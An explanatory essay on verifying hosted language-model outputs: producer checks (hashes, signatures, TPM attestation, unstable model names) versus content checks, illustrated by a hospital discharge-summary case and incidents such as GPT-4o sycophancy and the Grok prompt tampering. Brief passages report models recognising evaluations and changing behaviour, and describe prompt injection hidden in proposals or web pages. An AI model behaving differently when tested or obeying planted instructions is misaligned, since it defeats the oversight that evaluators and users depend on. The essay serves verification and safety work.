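# Runtime verification of machine outputs: checking the producer and checking the content

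## What it means to check a running system

Runtime verification is the part of computer science that checks systems while they run. *A Brief Account of Runtime Verification* (Leucker and Schallhart, 2008) defines it as the study of techniques for checking whether a run of a system satisfies or violates a given correctness property. The field grew out of model checking, which examines every possible execution of a system's design in advance, and has had its own workshop since 2001. Early work dealt with machines like anti-skid brakes and power plants. When a company runs a language model on its own computers and sells it over the internet, it can also be unclear whether the system that answered is the one somebody approved, a problem that a car maker monitoring its own brakes seldom has.

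Suppose a hospital drafts discharge summaries with a hosted language model, which runs on the provider's machines and is reached through an API (a programming interface). The model turns a doctor's notes into a draft, which a doctor then corrects and signs. In March the hospital's clinical safety committee tried the model on several hundred old cases, read the drafts and approved one exact configuration. Every day since then, the hospital has wanted to know whether the day's drafts still come from that configuration and whether they are still fit to put in front of a doctor. It can answer the first question with a producer check and the second with a content check, which evaluates the draft together with the notes behind it, whatever system wrote it.

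### Testing before release and verifying at run time

The committee's several hundred old cases were a test in the ordinary sense. Somebody chose the inputs beforehand, had an idea of what good output would look like, and compared the actual output with it. Runtime verification checks the system's actual run on whatever that day's patients bring, without prepared inputs, which is why Leucker and Schallhart call it "passive testing" and, where the checking program stays in the finished product, "testing forever".

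The situations in which they recommend runtime verification fit the hospital rather well. One is a system containing code whose source the user cannot see. Another is a system whose behaviour depends on surroundings that nobody can describe precisely in advance, such as next winter's patients. For safety-critical systems, they recommend monitoring even properties that have already been tested or proved, as a double check. But checking one run covers only that run, so a fault that appears only with a rare drug combination stays hidden until a patient takes it, whereas a good test in March might have found it sooner.

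Checking a run requires a record of it. Bartocci, Falcone and colleagues, in *Introduction to Runtime Verification*, call any observation about a system an event, and a finite sequence of events from a single run a trace. Their example is a traffic light, with events for the colours. In the hospital, a trace might contain four events: notes sent, patient record fetched, draft returned, doctor signs. A specification states in writing which traces are acceptable, and it must be exact enough for a machine to apply. "Summaries must be accurate" is too vague, but "No draft enters the patient's record before a doctor has signed it" is nearly exact enough. A program called a monitor could compare that rule with the trace as the trace grows.

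The choice of events to record limits what can be checked, because a specification can cover only what is in the trace. The hospital can log everything on its own side of the connection, but it can record what happens on the provider's side, including which model produced the draft, only if the provider supplies some evidence of it.

### Hashes, signatures and what has to work

To be useful, evidence must let the hospital identify a very large file exactly. A cryptographic hash function makes this possible by turning a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash or digest. The widely used function SHA-256 produces a 256-bit hash whether the file holds one sentence or a model of hundreds of gigabytes. According to *Hash Functions*, a page from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an approved function should make it computationally infeasible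 to find any two inputs with the same hash, an input that produces a given hash, or a second input with the same hash as a given input. The last property protects the hospital from a substitute file made to pass as the original.

According to NIST's *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (2002), any change to a message will very probably produce a different digest. A trivial change, such as an extra comma in an instruction file, produces a new digest just as a new model does, and the digests don't show which change was serious.

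A hash also doesn't show who computed it, but a digital signature can show who signed it. Under NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), the signer keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. The signer uses the private key to sign the message, usually by signing its hash, and anyone can check the signature with the public key. A valid signature shows that a holder of the private key signed the data and that nobody has altered it since. NIST warns that the scheme's security depends on keeping the private key secret, and that using a conforming product does not make the whole system secure. In the hospital's case, the provider's signature on a draft proves that the provider signed it, but not which model wrote it, unless something ties the key to the model. Attestation, in which hardware signs a statement about what a machine has loaded, is an attempt to do that.

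Every such check depends on parts that must work correctly for its result to be reliable. The standard term for these parts is the trusted computing base, which NIST's *trusted computing base (TCB)* entry defines as the totality of protection mechanisms, in hardware, firmware and software, that enforce a security policy. If the hospital's only evidence is a model name in the provider's response, then the trusted computing base for its producer check includes the provider's entire serving system.

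### What "authorized" requires

A configuration is authorized only if someone with the authority to approve it has done so. In the hospital, only the committee has that authority. The IT department that set up the connection cannot approve the configuration in its place, and neither can the provider, however thorough its own testing was. The committee must approve an exact object that others can recognise later without reconvening the committee. To recognise it, they need a reference value, which is the approved hash or setting, recorded where the people and programs doing the checking can find it.

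In *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, a document from the internet's main standards body, Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues describe the aim of such comparisons as learning whether the other end of a connection is in "an intended operating state". Someone must first have decided what that state is. If a technician takes a hash of whatever happens to be running, a matching hash the next day shows that nothing has changed, even if the system was the wrong one from the start.

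What, then, is the exact object? Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, count every component that may materially affect the behaviour under evaluation. For a hosted language model that comes to a fairly long list:

- The weights, which are the numbers that training produced, along with the numerical precision at which the host stores them.
- The system prompt, meaning the standing instructions that precede every request. The hospital writes one, and the provider may add its own.
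- Retrieval and tools: the search that fetches records or guidelines and puts them into the model's input, and any other programs that the model can call.
- Filters, usually smaller models that block or flag certain requests and answers.
- Sampling settings such as temperature, which controls how much chance enters the choice of each word.
- The serving code, including the routing that decides which machine gets a request.
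- The hardware, since different chips can round the same sum differently.

Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, sort changes to hosted models into a model layer (weights), a system layer (such as prompts, filters, retrieval and routing) and a surface layer (such as differences between a provider's chatbot and its API). They point out that current governance frameworks mainly cover the weights, while many changes happen in the other layers. Microsoft's Azure, for example, filters content by default for OpenAI models, while OpenAI's own API does not have that filtering. Together AI serves the open model gpt-oss-120b in a stated compressed number format, while Groq serves the same weights at an undisclosed precision. A hospital that evaluates a model through one host and then buys it through another is no longer using its approved configuration, perhaps without noticing.

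Some items on the list can't have a fixed hash. Patient records change by the hour, and a retrieval system that always returned March's records would be dangerous. The committee has to decide which parts must match exactly and which may vary. For example, it could approve the retrieval code and the database it draws on while letting the database's contents change.

### Why a product name is not enough

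The hospital's contract and software probably contain very little of this. They contain a model name, which is often an alias, a label that the provider moves from one version to the next. Google's documentation describes one kind of Gemini alias as always pointing to the latest stable model. The Chinese company DeepSeek kept the name deepseek-chat while the model behind it went through ten documented releases in nineteen months, by Abraham and Bucknall's count.

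In April 2025, ordinary users noticed that OpenAI's GPT-4o had become unusually agreeable. OpenAI traced the change to a training update that gave too much weight to users' short-term approval, and reversed it within four days. The model's name stayed the same throughout. If the hospital's committee had reviewed drafts that week, it would have approved or rejected a version that was no longer running the next week.

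*Specification and Detection of LLM Code Smells* (2025) gives programmers the standard advice to request a fixed version instead of an alias, record it with each run, and move to a new version only through a deliberate change procedure. This is good advice, but the hospital still has to take the provider's word that the version is fixed. It can also be hard to tell whether a name is an alias. *MC-CXR* (2026), a benchmark of how well models read chest X-rays, lists claude-opus-4-7 as an alias, but Abraham and Bucknall, relying on Anthropic's documentation, treat Anthropic's identifiers from the Claude 4.6 generation onward as fixed snapshots. *MC-CXR* also reports that in May 2026 the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google APIs returned no unchangeable identifier for the system behind them.

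Abraham and Bucknall examined nine companies that sell access to their own models and found no public way for an outsider to match the model answering an API call to the one in the company's published safety evaluation. OpenAI's report on GPT-5, for example, gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", but the API offers dated versions such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, and the report does not connect the two. One person did the scoring from public documents and ordinary API access, and a co-author audited the evidence. The result therefore means that no public link exists, but it is not evidence that any company swapped a model.

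The gap also looks avoidable. Replicate, which hosts other people's models, identifies each deployed version by a hash of its content and keeps old versions available, so an evaluator can note the hash and return to that version later. The customer still relies on Replicate to run the version that matches the hash.

### Referential stability

Ristea and Mavroudis formalize this problem by defining a resolution, written *r*, as a mapping from identifiers to system configurations, with the value ⊥ for identifiers that match no configuration. The resolution is stable for an identifier *i* over a context *C* if *r*(*i*; *c*) is the same configuration for every observation *c* in *C*. The context can be a period of time, a jurisdiction, a group of users, or some combination. An identifier may therefore be stable over an afternoon but not over a year, or for American accounts but not for European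 ones.

A safety claim about the system is "bound" when the resolution it relies on is stable across the context where people intend to use the claim, and when the identifier resolves to something. The second condition is needed because a retired model name that returns an error every time would satisfy the first.

Under this definition, the hospital committee's finding that "this model drafts acceptable summaries" includes two claims. The first is that some configuration did well in March, and the second is that requests sent under the same name in July reach that configuration. If only the first is true, the hospital has a sound finding about a system it can no longer identify. Ristea and Mavroudis see two options for an auditor in that position, both burdensome. The auditor can repeat the audit on a fixed schedule whether or not anything has changed, or treat every interaction as possibly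 involving an uncertified system.

Ristea and Mavroudis then tested the most detailed identifier that any provider supplied, a field called system_fingerprint that OpenAI's API has returned with each answer. OpenAI's *How to make your completions outputs consistent with the new seed parameter* (2023) describes it as an identifier for the current combination of weights, infrastructure and other settings on the server. Between 11 March and 10 May 2026, they sent requests under six OpenAI model names in batches of 100, always with the same prompt, temperature zero and a fixed seed (a number that makes the random choices repeatable). They used one account at one internet address throughout, so that differences in the field would come from OpenAI's side. This gave 11,600 observations per name, 69,600 in all.

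| Model name requested | Distinct fingerprints | Share of the commonest one |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | 37 | 18.8% |
| gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | 77 | 14.8% |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | 129 | 10.2% |
| gpt-4o | 137 | 10.4% |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | 163 | 8.4% |
| gpt-4.1 | 223 | 7.2% |

Four of the six are dated versions, which programmers choose so that nothing will change. An auditor who had recorded a single fingerprint for one of them would have seen it again in fewer than one in five requests, even if it was the most common one, so the field is useless as a reference value.

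The fingerprints don't show whether the models themselves changed, because OpenAI's description of the field covers infrastructure as well as weights. The description also mentions updates to the numerical configuration "a few times a year", which is hard to reconcile with 223 values in two months. Perhaps many groups of machines with slightly different software were serving the same name at once, but OpenAI has not documented the field precisely enough to settle this. The field does seem to depend on which model is loaded, as well as on much else. The gpt-4o alias and the August 2024 version shared 121 fingerprints, as one would expect if OpenAI was sending requests for the alias to that version, while the May and November 2024 versions shared none with any other name. If the weights under a dated name did not change, all the variation within that name came from the other layers.

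A changed fingerprint also does not prove that behaviour has changed. OpenAI's *Advanced usage* guide says only that developers "may see different outputs" when the fingerprint differs, and Ristea and Mavroudis counted fingerprints without reporting whether the answers changed with them. Text can also vary while the fingerprint stays the same. In OpenAI's 2023 demonstration, five requests with the same seed and fingerprint, all at temperature zero, produced four different texts.

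This somewhat weakens the paper's larger conclusion. By its definition, a name is unstable when it leads to more than one *materially* different configuration, and a count of fingerprints cannot separate material differences from trivial ones. A new fingerprint value might reflect a chip that rounds differently and alters one word in a hundred drafts, or a new filter that strips out drug doses, and the hospital cannot tell which from the string. OpenAI has since deprecated the field and left it out of its newer API. Ristea and Mavroudis look instead to attestation from inside the provider's machines and to behavioural fingerprinting, which means sending a model chosen questions from outside and comparing its answers with stored ones.

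## Why knowing who produced an output does not settle whether it is acceptable

Even if the provider solved its naming problem and every draft reached the hospital with sound proof that the approved configuration had written it, a doctor would still have to read each draft. The proof would rule out a swapped or altered system as a cause of bad drafts, but it would not rule out faults that the approved system already had when the committee approved it.

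### Two claims about the same text

A content claim, *C*(*x*, *y*), is true or false based only on the doctor's notes, *x*, and the draft summary, *y*. For example, anyone with both texts can check at any time whether every drug in the summary appears in the notes, without knowing where the summary came from. The truth of a producer claim depends on which machine computed *y*, with which weights and prompt, and from what input.

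Two identical strings can have different producers. Suppose the approved configuration writes "Continue amoxicillin for five days" on Monday, and on Tuesday a cheaper model writes the same five words from the same notes. Any claim about the content is either true on both days or false on both, but "the approved configuration wrote this" is true on Monday and false on Tuesday. A program that reads only the notes (*x*) and the draft (*y*) must return the same result both times, so it can't determine whether the approved configuration wrote the draft. Evidence of the producer has to come from outside the text, for example from a signature made when the system produced the draft.

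Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, call the strongest form of such evidence computational integrity, meaning assurance that Output = Program(Input). They distinguish the program from the intention behind it. In their example, someone writes a program to make a car stop at stop signs. Proof that the program ran on the camera's video doesn't show that the program recognises stop signs.

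When would "*S* produced *y*" guarantee that *y* is acceptable? Only if this holds:

> for every input *x*, and every output *y* that *S* can give on *x*, *C*(*x*, *y*) is true.

Some programs can be shown to produce only acceptable outputs. A programmer can prove that a short sorting routine is correct for every possible list, and from then on, evidence that the routine ran on a list is also evidence that the result is sorted. A language model computes a probability for each possible next word and then draws one at random, usually after discarding the least likely candidates, so the same input can lead to many different outputs. Nobody can show that all of them are acceptable. At best, someone can give a failure rate for inputs of a certain kind.

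Conversely, an acceptable draft does not prove that *S* wrote it, because any competent doctor could write one from those notes.

*C* is also limited by the judgment of the person who wrote it. If the notes name the wrong leg, a draft that follows them satisfies "the summary agrees with the notes" but is still wrong about the patient.

### The right system, a bad output

Between August and early September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's serving systems made its Claude models give some customers worse answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes the worse answers to infrastructure alone.

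One fault sent some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected about 0.8% of requests at first, but a routine load-balancing change on 29 August raised the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour two days later. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, during that period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Another fault, a misconfiguration on servers using Google's TPU chips, occasionally gave a high probability to words that made no sense in context, so a person asking in English might see Thai characters in the middle of the answer.

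The remaining fault is the hardest for a producer check to deal with. To save time, Anthropic's code used an approximate method to find the most probable next words. A bug in the compiler (the program that turns code into instructions for a chip) sometimes made this method return completely wrong candidates, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations. A workaround from December 2024 had masked the bug until August, when engineers removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the underlying cause. After that, the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

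A check of the weights alone would have passed throughout. A check that also covered routing could have caught the misdirected requests if its reference values specified the right group of servers. But Anthropic had deliberately deployed the code that triggered the compiler bug, so even a strict check against the company's own approved values would have passed. The hospital's committee, with reference values from March, would have received an alarm in August, but it would also have received one for every harmless update that summer.

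In April 2025, OpenAI mistakenly approved an overly agreeable version of GPT-4o. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes the review, which included automated evaluations, safety tests, hands-on sessions with experienced staff, and a trial with a small number of users. The automated results generally looked good and the trial users seemed to like the model, but some expert testers reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, and it launched the model based on the trial.

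The ChatGPT version that endorsed users' doubts and fuelled their anger was the one OpenAI had authorized, so a producer check against OpenAI's reference values would have passed on every request. OpenAI changed ChatGPT's system prompt on Sunday night to limit the damage and began the full rollback on Monday. Anyone comparing the prompt's hash with the approved one would have seen the first alarm on Sunday night, just as the answers were starting to improve.

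### Approved weights, unauthorized instructions

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, replies to posts on the social network X. For a few hours on 14 May 2025, it kept raising claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, including one about a baseball player's statistics. xAI said that an unauthorized change to the bot's prompt, made at about 3:15 that morning Pacific time, had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The company's statement is quoted in 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025).

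xAI did have an authorization procedure. In the part of the statement that appears in Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025), the company acknowledged that somebody had circumvented its code review for prompt changes. Nothing in the statement points to a change in the weights, so a hash of the weights would presumably have matched all day. A hash of the prompt, compared with the last reviewed version, would have failed from 3:15 onward, before most Americans were awake to see the replies. It is hard to think of a better advertisement for producer checks, as long as they cover the whole configuration.

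Two months later, Grok drew criticism again for echoing extremist posts. According to NDTV, xAI said that a flawed update, live for 16 hours, had exposed the bot to such posts through code "independent of the underlying language model". If that update had gone through the normal review, a hash of the entire configuration would have matched the expected value even while Grok was repeating the posts.

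### A valid signature on a false picture

The same problem arises with photographs. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes a standard for attaching signed records, which C2PA (2025) calls Content Credentials, to photographs and other files. It defines provenance as facts about the history of a piece of content, and says that the standard does not determine whether the recorded facts are true. Software that validates a credential checks that the record belongs to the file, is correctly formed, and has not been tampered with.

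Nikon added the standard to its Z6III camera on 27 August 2025. Nikon (2025) announced a service that "increases the credibility of images", a bolder promise than any in the standard. Nikon confirmed a fault on 4 September, after the photographer Adam Horshack found that the camera's multiple exposure mode would accept an image file from another camera and sign the result.

PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) recounts how Horshack then generated a picture of a pug flying an airliner, encoded it in Nikon's raw file format, and grafted it onto a file from a second Z6III that had no signing certificate. He loaded that file into the signing camera in multiple exposure mode, and the camera produced a signed photograph of the pug, although he had not stolen a key or broken any cryptography.

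The signature was valid, and this camera had signed the file. But a viewer would naturally conclude that the camera had also photographed the scene, which was false. The case is therefore partly a failed producer check as well, because Nikon's signature covered the last step in the picture's history and people read it as covering the first. Even with the flaw repaired, a signature would not show that a picture was truthful, because a faultless camera would also sign a photograph of a computer screen or of a staged accident.

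Nikon told registered users by email that it would invalidate all certificates issued since the launch. According to the text in Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice*, the credentials on their pictures "cannot be used as proof of provenance". This applied equally to honest photographs taken in those weeks, even though the images were unchanged and as accurate as before.

Validation tools also went on accepting Horshack's pug image for a while after the revocation because, as PetaPixel reported, the available tools did not check by default whether a certificate had been revoked. When he forced the check, the image failed, as it should have.

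### The wrong system, a good output

The opposite case, an unauthorized producer with an acceptable output, is seldom reported because nobody has a reason to complain. The closest record of it comes from "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to resell access to well-known models. *AEX* (Guan, 2026) summarises an audit by Zhang and colleagues, who found 17 such services in use across 187 research papers. Of the endpoints they tested, 45.83% failed a check of the model's identity. Performance differed from the official model's by as much as 47.21%.

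That last figure is the largest gap they report, and even a poor substitute answers many questions correctly. A service that was always wrong would be unlikely to appear in so many papers, so the researchers who used it presumably received many correct answers from a model they had not asked for. The same audit found services whose identity appeared to match but whose behaviour did not.

If a substitute wrote a perfectly good summary for the hospital, the text would not harm the patient, but the committee would still have reason to object. It has no evidence about how often the substitute fails, and one good draft is weak evidence about the next. The patient's notes may also have gone to a company with no right to see them. Both objections concern the service rather than the draft. In a few fields, a complete content check makes the producer almost irrelevant to correctness, as when a small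 program verifies every step of a mathematical proof.

### From a trusted producer to a trusted output

Even so, people reason from source to content all the time, and often sensibly. Allen and colleagues discuss programs that fetch data from the web, where a cryptographic check can prove that a weather report came from a particular site but not that it is raining. They add that a trustworthy source is often a strong proxy for trustworthy data. In the hospital, the reasoning behind that proxy would go like this:

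1. The committee evaluated a system, *S*.
2. The evaluation was sound, so passing it meant that *S* rarely writes an unacceptable draft.
3. This draft came from *S*.
4. Today's notes resemble the notes used in the evaluation.
5. *S* behaves in use as it behaved in the evaluation.

A producer check supplies evidence that a draft came from *S*. The conclusion that the draft is probably acceptable also depends on other premises, which need their own evidence.

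**Somebody evaluated *S*.** The hospital's committee ran its own trial, so it has better evidence than a customer who relies on the developer's published safety results. Abraham and Bucknall found that outsiders have no public way to match those results to the model that answers an API call. Such a customer may have excellent proof of which configuration is running but no evaluation of that configuration. The same problem arises when a developer tests the bare model and the customer then adds a prompt, a search tool and a filter.

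Accepting an output because of who produced it assumes that the producer was evaluated properly. OpenAI's tests did not cover the behaviour that went wrong in GPT-4o. In August 2025, Anthropic's evaluations failed to show the degradation that users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. The company concluded that it had relied too heavily on noisy tests. Both companies had far larger testing programmes than any hospital committee. A test on a few hundred old cases can reveal a common fault but will usually miss a rare one.

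Relying on a model's test results assumes that today's inputs resemble the tested ones. Inputs change when winter brings different illnesses or new drugs come into use, and a doctor who has learned that the model copes with abbreviations may start writing shorter notes. Such drift is gradual, and the committee can watch for it. Inputs chosen to cause a failure are a worse problem. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) considers applicants who hide instructions to a scoring model in their proposals, in white text or in a file's metadata. A failure rate measured on ordinary proposals doesn't apply to a proposal written to exploit the model. Similarly, an agent (a model that acts through tools) can follow commands planted in a web page and still pass every check that it is the approved agent.

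An output can also depend on things other than its input. Anthropic's compiler bug appeared only at certain batch sizes (the number of requests a server processes together). Whether the bug affected one customer's answer could therefore depend on how many other requests the server was processing with it.

Accepting an output because of who produced it assumes that **the system behaves in use as it does in tests**. This can be taken for granted with most machines, but not with current models, because they can suspect that they are being tested, as *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports. According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic's 2026 risk report found that in some scenarios its models recognised an evaluation and changed their behaviour.

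The hospital needs a model that behaves the same whether or not it believes it is being evaluated, which cheema (2026) calls evaluation invariance in the forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. According to the post, Anthropic's reviewers looked inside Claude Mythos 5.2 during automated behaviour audits and linked the model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice it made in 43% of the transcripts. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 36%. The post also says that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how far this changed the results, or in which direction. A producer check does not help, because the model has the same weights and the same hash during the test and outside it.

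The assumption can fail for much duller reasons. Anthropic's engineers found that the compiler bug changed with whether they had debugging tools switched on.

### One failure in ten thousand

Suppose that all five statements are true and that *S* is very good. It writes an unacceptable output once in 10,000 times, and the provider serves a million outputs a day to all its customers. The expected number of bad outputs is

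1,000,000 × 1/10,000 = 100 a day.

If the failures are independent, there will usually be between about 80 and 120 bad drafts a day, and a day with none will practically never happen. Each bad draft can still carry a valid signature, a matching hash and a truthful statement that *S* produced it. A hospital that takes 200 drafts a day from this provider would receive a bad one about every 50 days.

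The committee's trial would probably not have revealed this failure rate. With 300 old cases, the chance of seeing at least one failure is about 3%. If all 300 drafts were fine, the committee could be 95% confident only that the failure rate was below about 1%, which is a hundred times the true rate. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, someone would have to read about 30,000 drafts and find no failures.

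A producer check can prevent only the extra failures caused by substituting another system. Suppose, using the same figures, that the provider quietly sends 5% of requests to a cheaper model that fails once in 1,000 times. The approved system, *S*, then produces 95 bad outputs a day and the cheaper model produces 50, for a total of 145. A perfect producer check that forced all the traffic back to *S* would reduce the total to 100. Reducing it further would require better systems or checks on the outputs themselves.

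Real failures also tend to cluster. A failure rate averaged over a year would have understated the risk to a customer on the wrong Anthropic server, because the routing was "sticky" and usually sent follow-up requests to the same server.

### Attesting properties instead of hashes

In ordinary remote attestation, a machine sends a signed hash of the program it is running, and the other party looks the hash up in a list of approved software. In *Semantic Remote Attestation*, Haldar, Chandra and Franz (2004) objected that this identifies the program but does not show whether it obeys a security policy, which is what the remote party wants to know. Belief that the program obeys the policy is, they wrote, "based purely on trust, not on verification", generally trust in the vendor's claims.

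They also objected, on practical grounds, that users install patches in different combinations and each combination gives a different hash. Twenty optional patches allow more than a million combinations, even before counting the order of installation. A list of approved hashes will always be out of date, and users may have to delay a security fix to keep their configuration on the list.

Haldar and colleagues proposed instead running the program inside a trusted virtual machine, a layer of software like the one that runs Java programs. Rather than asking for a hash, the remote party asks the virtual machine to check that the program has a required property, so any program with that property can pass, whoever wrote it. The virtual machine can analyse the program's code, which keeps a good deal of readable structure in languages like Java, and confirm, for example, that the program handles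 input and output only through a restricted interface. It can also watch the program run and report its current state and inputs. The remote party can send its own test code too, such as a set of arithmetic problems to find out how the machine rounds numbers. Haldar and colleagues built a prototype with two applications, a simplified peer-to-peer network and a distributed computing system.

Bechtold (2005), in *Semantic Remote Attestation*, agreed that the aim of attestation is, or should be, to learn whether a program behaves maliciously rather than which program it is. But the method still relies on hashes, because the remote party has to trust the virtual machine and everything beneath it, and Haldar and colleagues attest those layers with the standard signed hash. They have moved the hash to a component that changes less often and that experts can examine once for everyone.

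The method also works only for properties that software can derive or enforce. A virtual machine could ensure that the hospital's summarising program contacts no server except the one holding patient records. But no known analysis of a model's weights can establish that the summary includes every allergy, because the weights are billions of numbers with none of the readable structure that program analysis relies on. Some newer schemes attest only that a named safety filter ran on the output, which does not show that the filter was right.

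Ahmad-Reza Sadeghi and Christian Stüble proposed a related idea the same year in *Property-based Attestation for Computing Platforms* (2004). In the certificate-based version, a trusted third party examines a configuration and certifies that it has a certain property. The machine then shows that such a certificate covers its configuration, so the remote party learns about the property without needing the details of the software. This protects the owner's privacy and makes it harder for, say, a music service to turn customers away merely because they use a rival's operating system. After an update, the certifier can issue a new certificate for the same property, and the remote party doesn't have to change anything.

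For the hospital, such a certificate might state that a configuration "drafts acceptable discharge summaries". The certifier would have had to test the configuration, so its tests would replace the committee's, with the same limits on sample size and the same doubts about next winter's patients. Certificates also have to be revoked when the certifier was wrong. Haldar and colleagues listed revocation among the weaknesses of ordinary attestation, because checking a revocation list at every attestation would be very inefficient and checking it at intervals leaves a delay. Two decades later, the validation tools that accepted Horshack's pug were outside Nikon's control and skipped the revocation check by default.

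Property attestation therefore works best for narrow, mechanical requirements, such as which servers a program may contact or which interface it must use. It adds least to checking the medical quality of a draft, which is where the hospital most wants help.

### What a producer check is still good for

A producer check is needed to show that the committee's work in March applies to a draft written in July. With that check, a single evaluation can support millions of later outputs, but only as far as the evaluation itself was credible. Hardware can also strengthen the evidence from the evaluation. Bicakci describes work on attestable audits, in which an auditor runs safety tests inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), an area of a chip isolated from the machine's operator. Outsiders can then verify which model the auditor tested and that nobody altered the results.

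Producer checks also catch the substitution of one model for another, even when no reader would notice it. A cheaper model's drafts may look as fluent as the approved model's, and a doctor who sees ten drafts a day could not tell that the error rate had risen from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000. A check of the model's hash would reveal the change on the first request.

Checks on the producer may matter most after something has gone wrong. Under Bicakci's proposal for public grant agencies, the system would produce a signed and timestamped bundle for each application. The bundle would link a hash of the original file, a hash of the cleaned-up text that the model received, a measurement of the model and scoring rubric, and the resulting evaluation. If a rejected applicant suspected that somebody had used the wrong rubric, removed a section of the proposal, or changed the score afterwards, an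 appeal board could check each suspicion against the bundle. But Bicakci says that attestation "does not certify that the model made a good decision". An applicant who thought the rubric itself was unfair would have to argue that separately, though the bundle would identify which rubric was used.

Guan's AEX is a less demanding form of receipt, in which the provider or another trusted issuer signs a statement linking a request to its response. The receipt doesn't prove which weights ran or that no hidden prompt was involved, and if the issuer is dishonest, it proves only that the issuer signed. It would still stop a provider from denying that it sent a particular draft and a customer from inventing one.

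Records of what produced each output could also help trace faults. According to Anthropic's account of its August faults, each one caused different symptoms on different platforms at different rates, and the company had no clear way to connect users' complaints with its recent changes. If every answer had carried a reliable record of its server pool and software version, engineers could have sorted the complaints by configuration and would probably have noticed the misrouted requests weeks earlier. If a doctor found a dangerous draft at a hospital with such records, the hospital could look up the configuration that produced it, stop using that configuration, and review every other draft it had produced.

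## How hardware attestation ties a running system to its outputs

Hardware attestation starts from a component that the operator of a provider's machine can't easily rewrite, and records what the machine loads after it. The hospital can't rely on the machine's software to report its own hash, because altered software could return the approved one.

### Measuring each stage before it runs

A computer starts in stages. In an example from Birkholz and colleagues, code in read-only memory (ROM) loads a bootloader, which loads the kernel, the core of the operating system. Suppose the kernel on the provider's machine then loads the program that serves the model. In a measured boot, each stage hashes the next one and records the hash before starting it. If the kernel has been tampered with, the bootloader records its hash before the kernel runs, so the kernel cannot hide the change.

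The hashes have to go somewhere that later software can't erase. Many computers have a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip with registers that software can't set to a value of its choice. During a boot, software can only extend a register, which replaces the old value according to the formula

> new = H(old || measurement)

where H is a hash function such as SHA-256 and || means joining two values end to end. The boot registers go back to their starting value only when the machine restarts.

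Real hashes are too long to follow by eye, so this example uses a toy hash that appends the two-digit measurement to the two-digit register value, divides the result by 97 and keeps the remainder. The register starts at 00, and the measurements are 12 for the bootloader, 45 for the kernel and 78 for the serving program. The bootloader gives 0012, which leaves a remainder of 12 as the new register value. The kernel then gives 1245, which leaves 81, and the serving program gives 8178, which leaves 30.

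| What the machine loads | Measurements in order | Register after each step |
|---|---|---|
| Approved configuration | 12, 45, 78 | 12, 81, 30 |
| Slightly altered kernel | 12, 46, 78 | 12, 82, 33 |
| Same parts, last two swapped | 12, 78, 45 | 12, 17, 96 |

The formula detects the swap because each new value depends on everything before it, whereas the sum of the measurements would be the same in either order.

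The toy hash would not stop an attacker, though. An altered kernel could reach the approved value, 30, by extending the register once more with a measurement of 28, because 3328 leaves a remainder of 30. With SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find a measurement that produces the approved value.

A wrong final value shows that something differs but not what, so machines usually also send a log of the individual measurements. The verifier recalculates the final value from the log. If the result matches the register's value, nobody has altered, dropped or reordered an entry.

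All of this depends on the ROM code, the root of trust here. Birkholz and colleagues point out that a TPM relies on another component to supply its measurements. If the ROM code recorded the approved bootloader's hash and then started a different bootloader, every later check would pass. The register also records programs only as they load, so it doesn't reflect later changes to a program in memory.

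### The signed quote

To get the register's value to the hospital safely, the chip signs it. The verifier first sends a nonce, a random number that it has not used before. The TPM signs the register values together with the nonce, using a private key that stays inside the chip, and the result is called a quote. The verifier then checks the following:

1. The signature is valid, and a chain of certificates links the signing key to a manufacturer that the verifier trusts. Otherwise anybody could make up a key and sign anything.
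2. The nonce is the one it just sent. Otherwise the provider could replay a quote from March, before it changed the system.
3. The register values match the reference values.

Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, ran a small version of this on a software emulation of a TPM, with a stand-in for the model's hash in one of the registers. The quote passed when the registers held the expected values and the nonce was fresh. When Sokolov extended the register with a different model hash, the signature was still valid but the registers no longer matched the expected values. An old quote failed against a new nonce. This shows that the steps work together, but an emulated chip offers no protection against the person running the emulator, and Sokolov calls the result a feasibility demonstration.

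### Who does what

Most later work uses the standard names that Birkholz and colleagues give the parties. The machine that produces the evidence is the attester. The verifier judges the evidence and passes its result to the relying party, which decides how to act on it. An endorser, typically the chip's manufacturer, vouches for the hardware and its keys. A reference value provider supplies the approved measurements. One of their opening examples closely resembles the hospital's case. In it, a healthcare system refuses to send electronic records to a machine that is not known to be in a good state.

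In the hospital, the relying party would be the software that sends doctors' notes to the provider, the attester would be the provider's server, and the endorser might be Intel. The reference values would have to come from the clinical safety committee, which would probably copy them from the provider's documentation during the March trial, after confirming that the machine it was testing produced the same values.

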